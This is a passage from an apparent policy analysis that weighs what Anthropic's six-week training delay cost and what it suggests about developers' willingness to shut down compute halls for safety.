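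The delay seems to have cost less than its length suggests. Under the model, leaving 100 megawatts of chips idle for six weeks would have cost about $100 million, but Anthropic's research continued, so the chips were probably used for other work. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that, because research continued, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Investors didn't seem to mind either, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news.

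The delay shows that a leading developer will postpone its most important training run for protection. It is weaker evidence that a developer would close a hall, because a 180-day closure lasts more than four times as long and stops every other use of the chips. Anthropic also rents most of its computing, so it would have to persuade an owner to close the hall and agree with that owner on who pays the $2.4 million a day.
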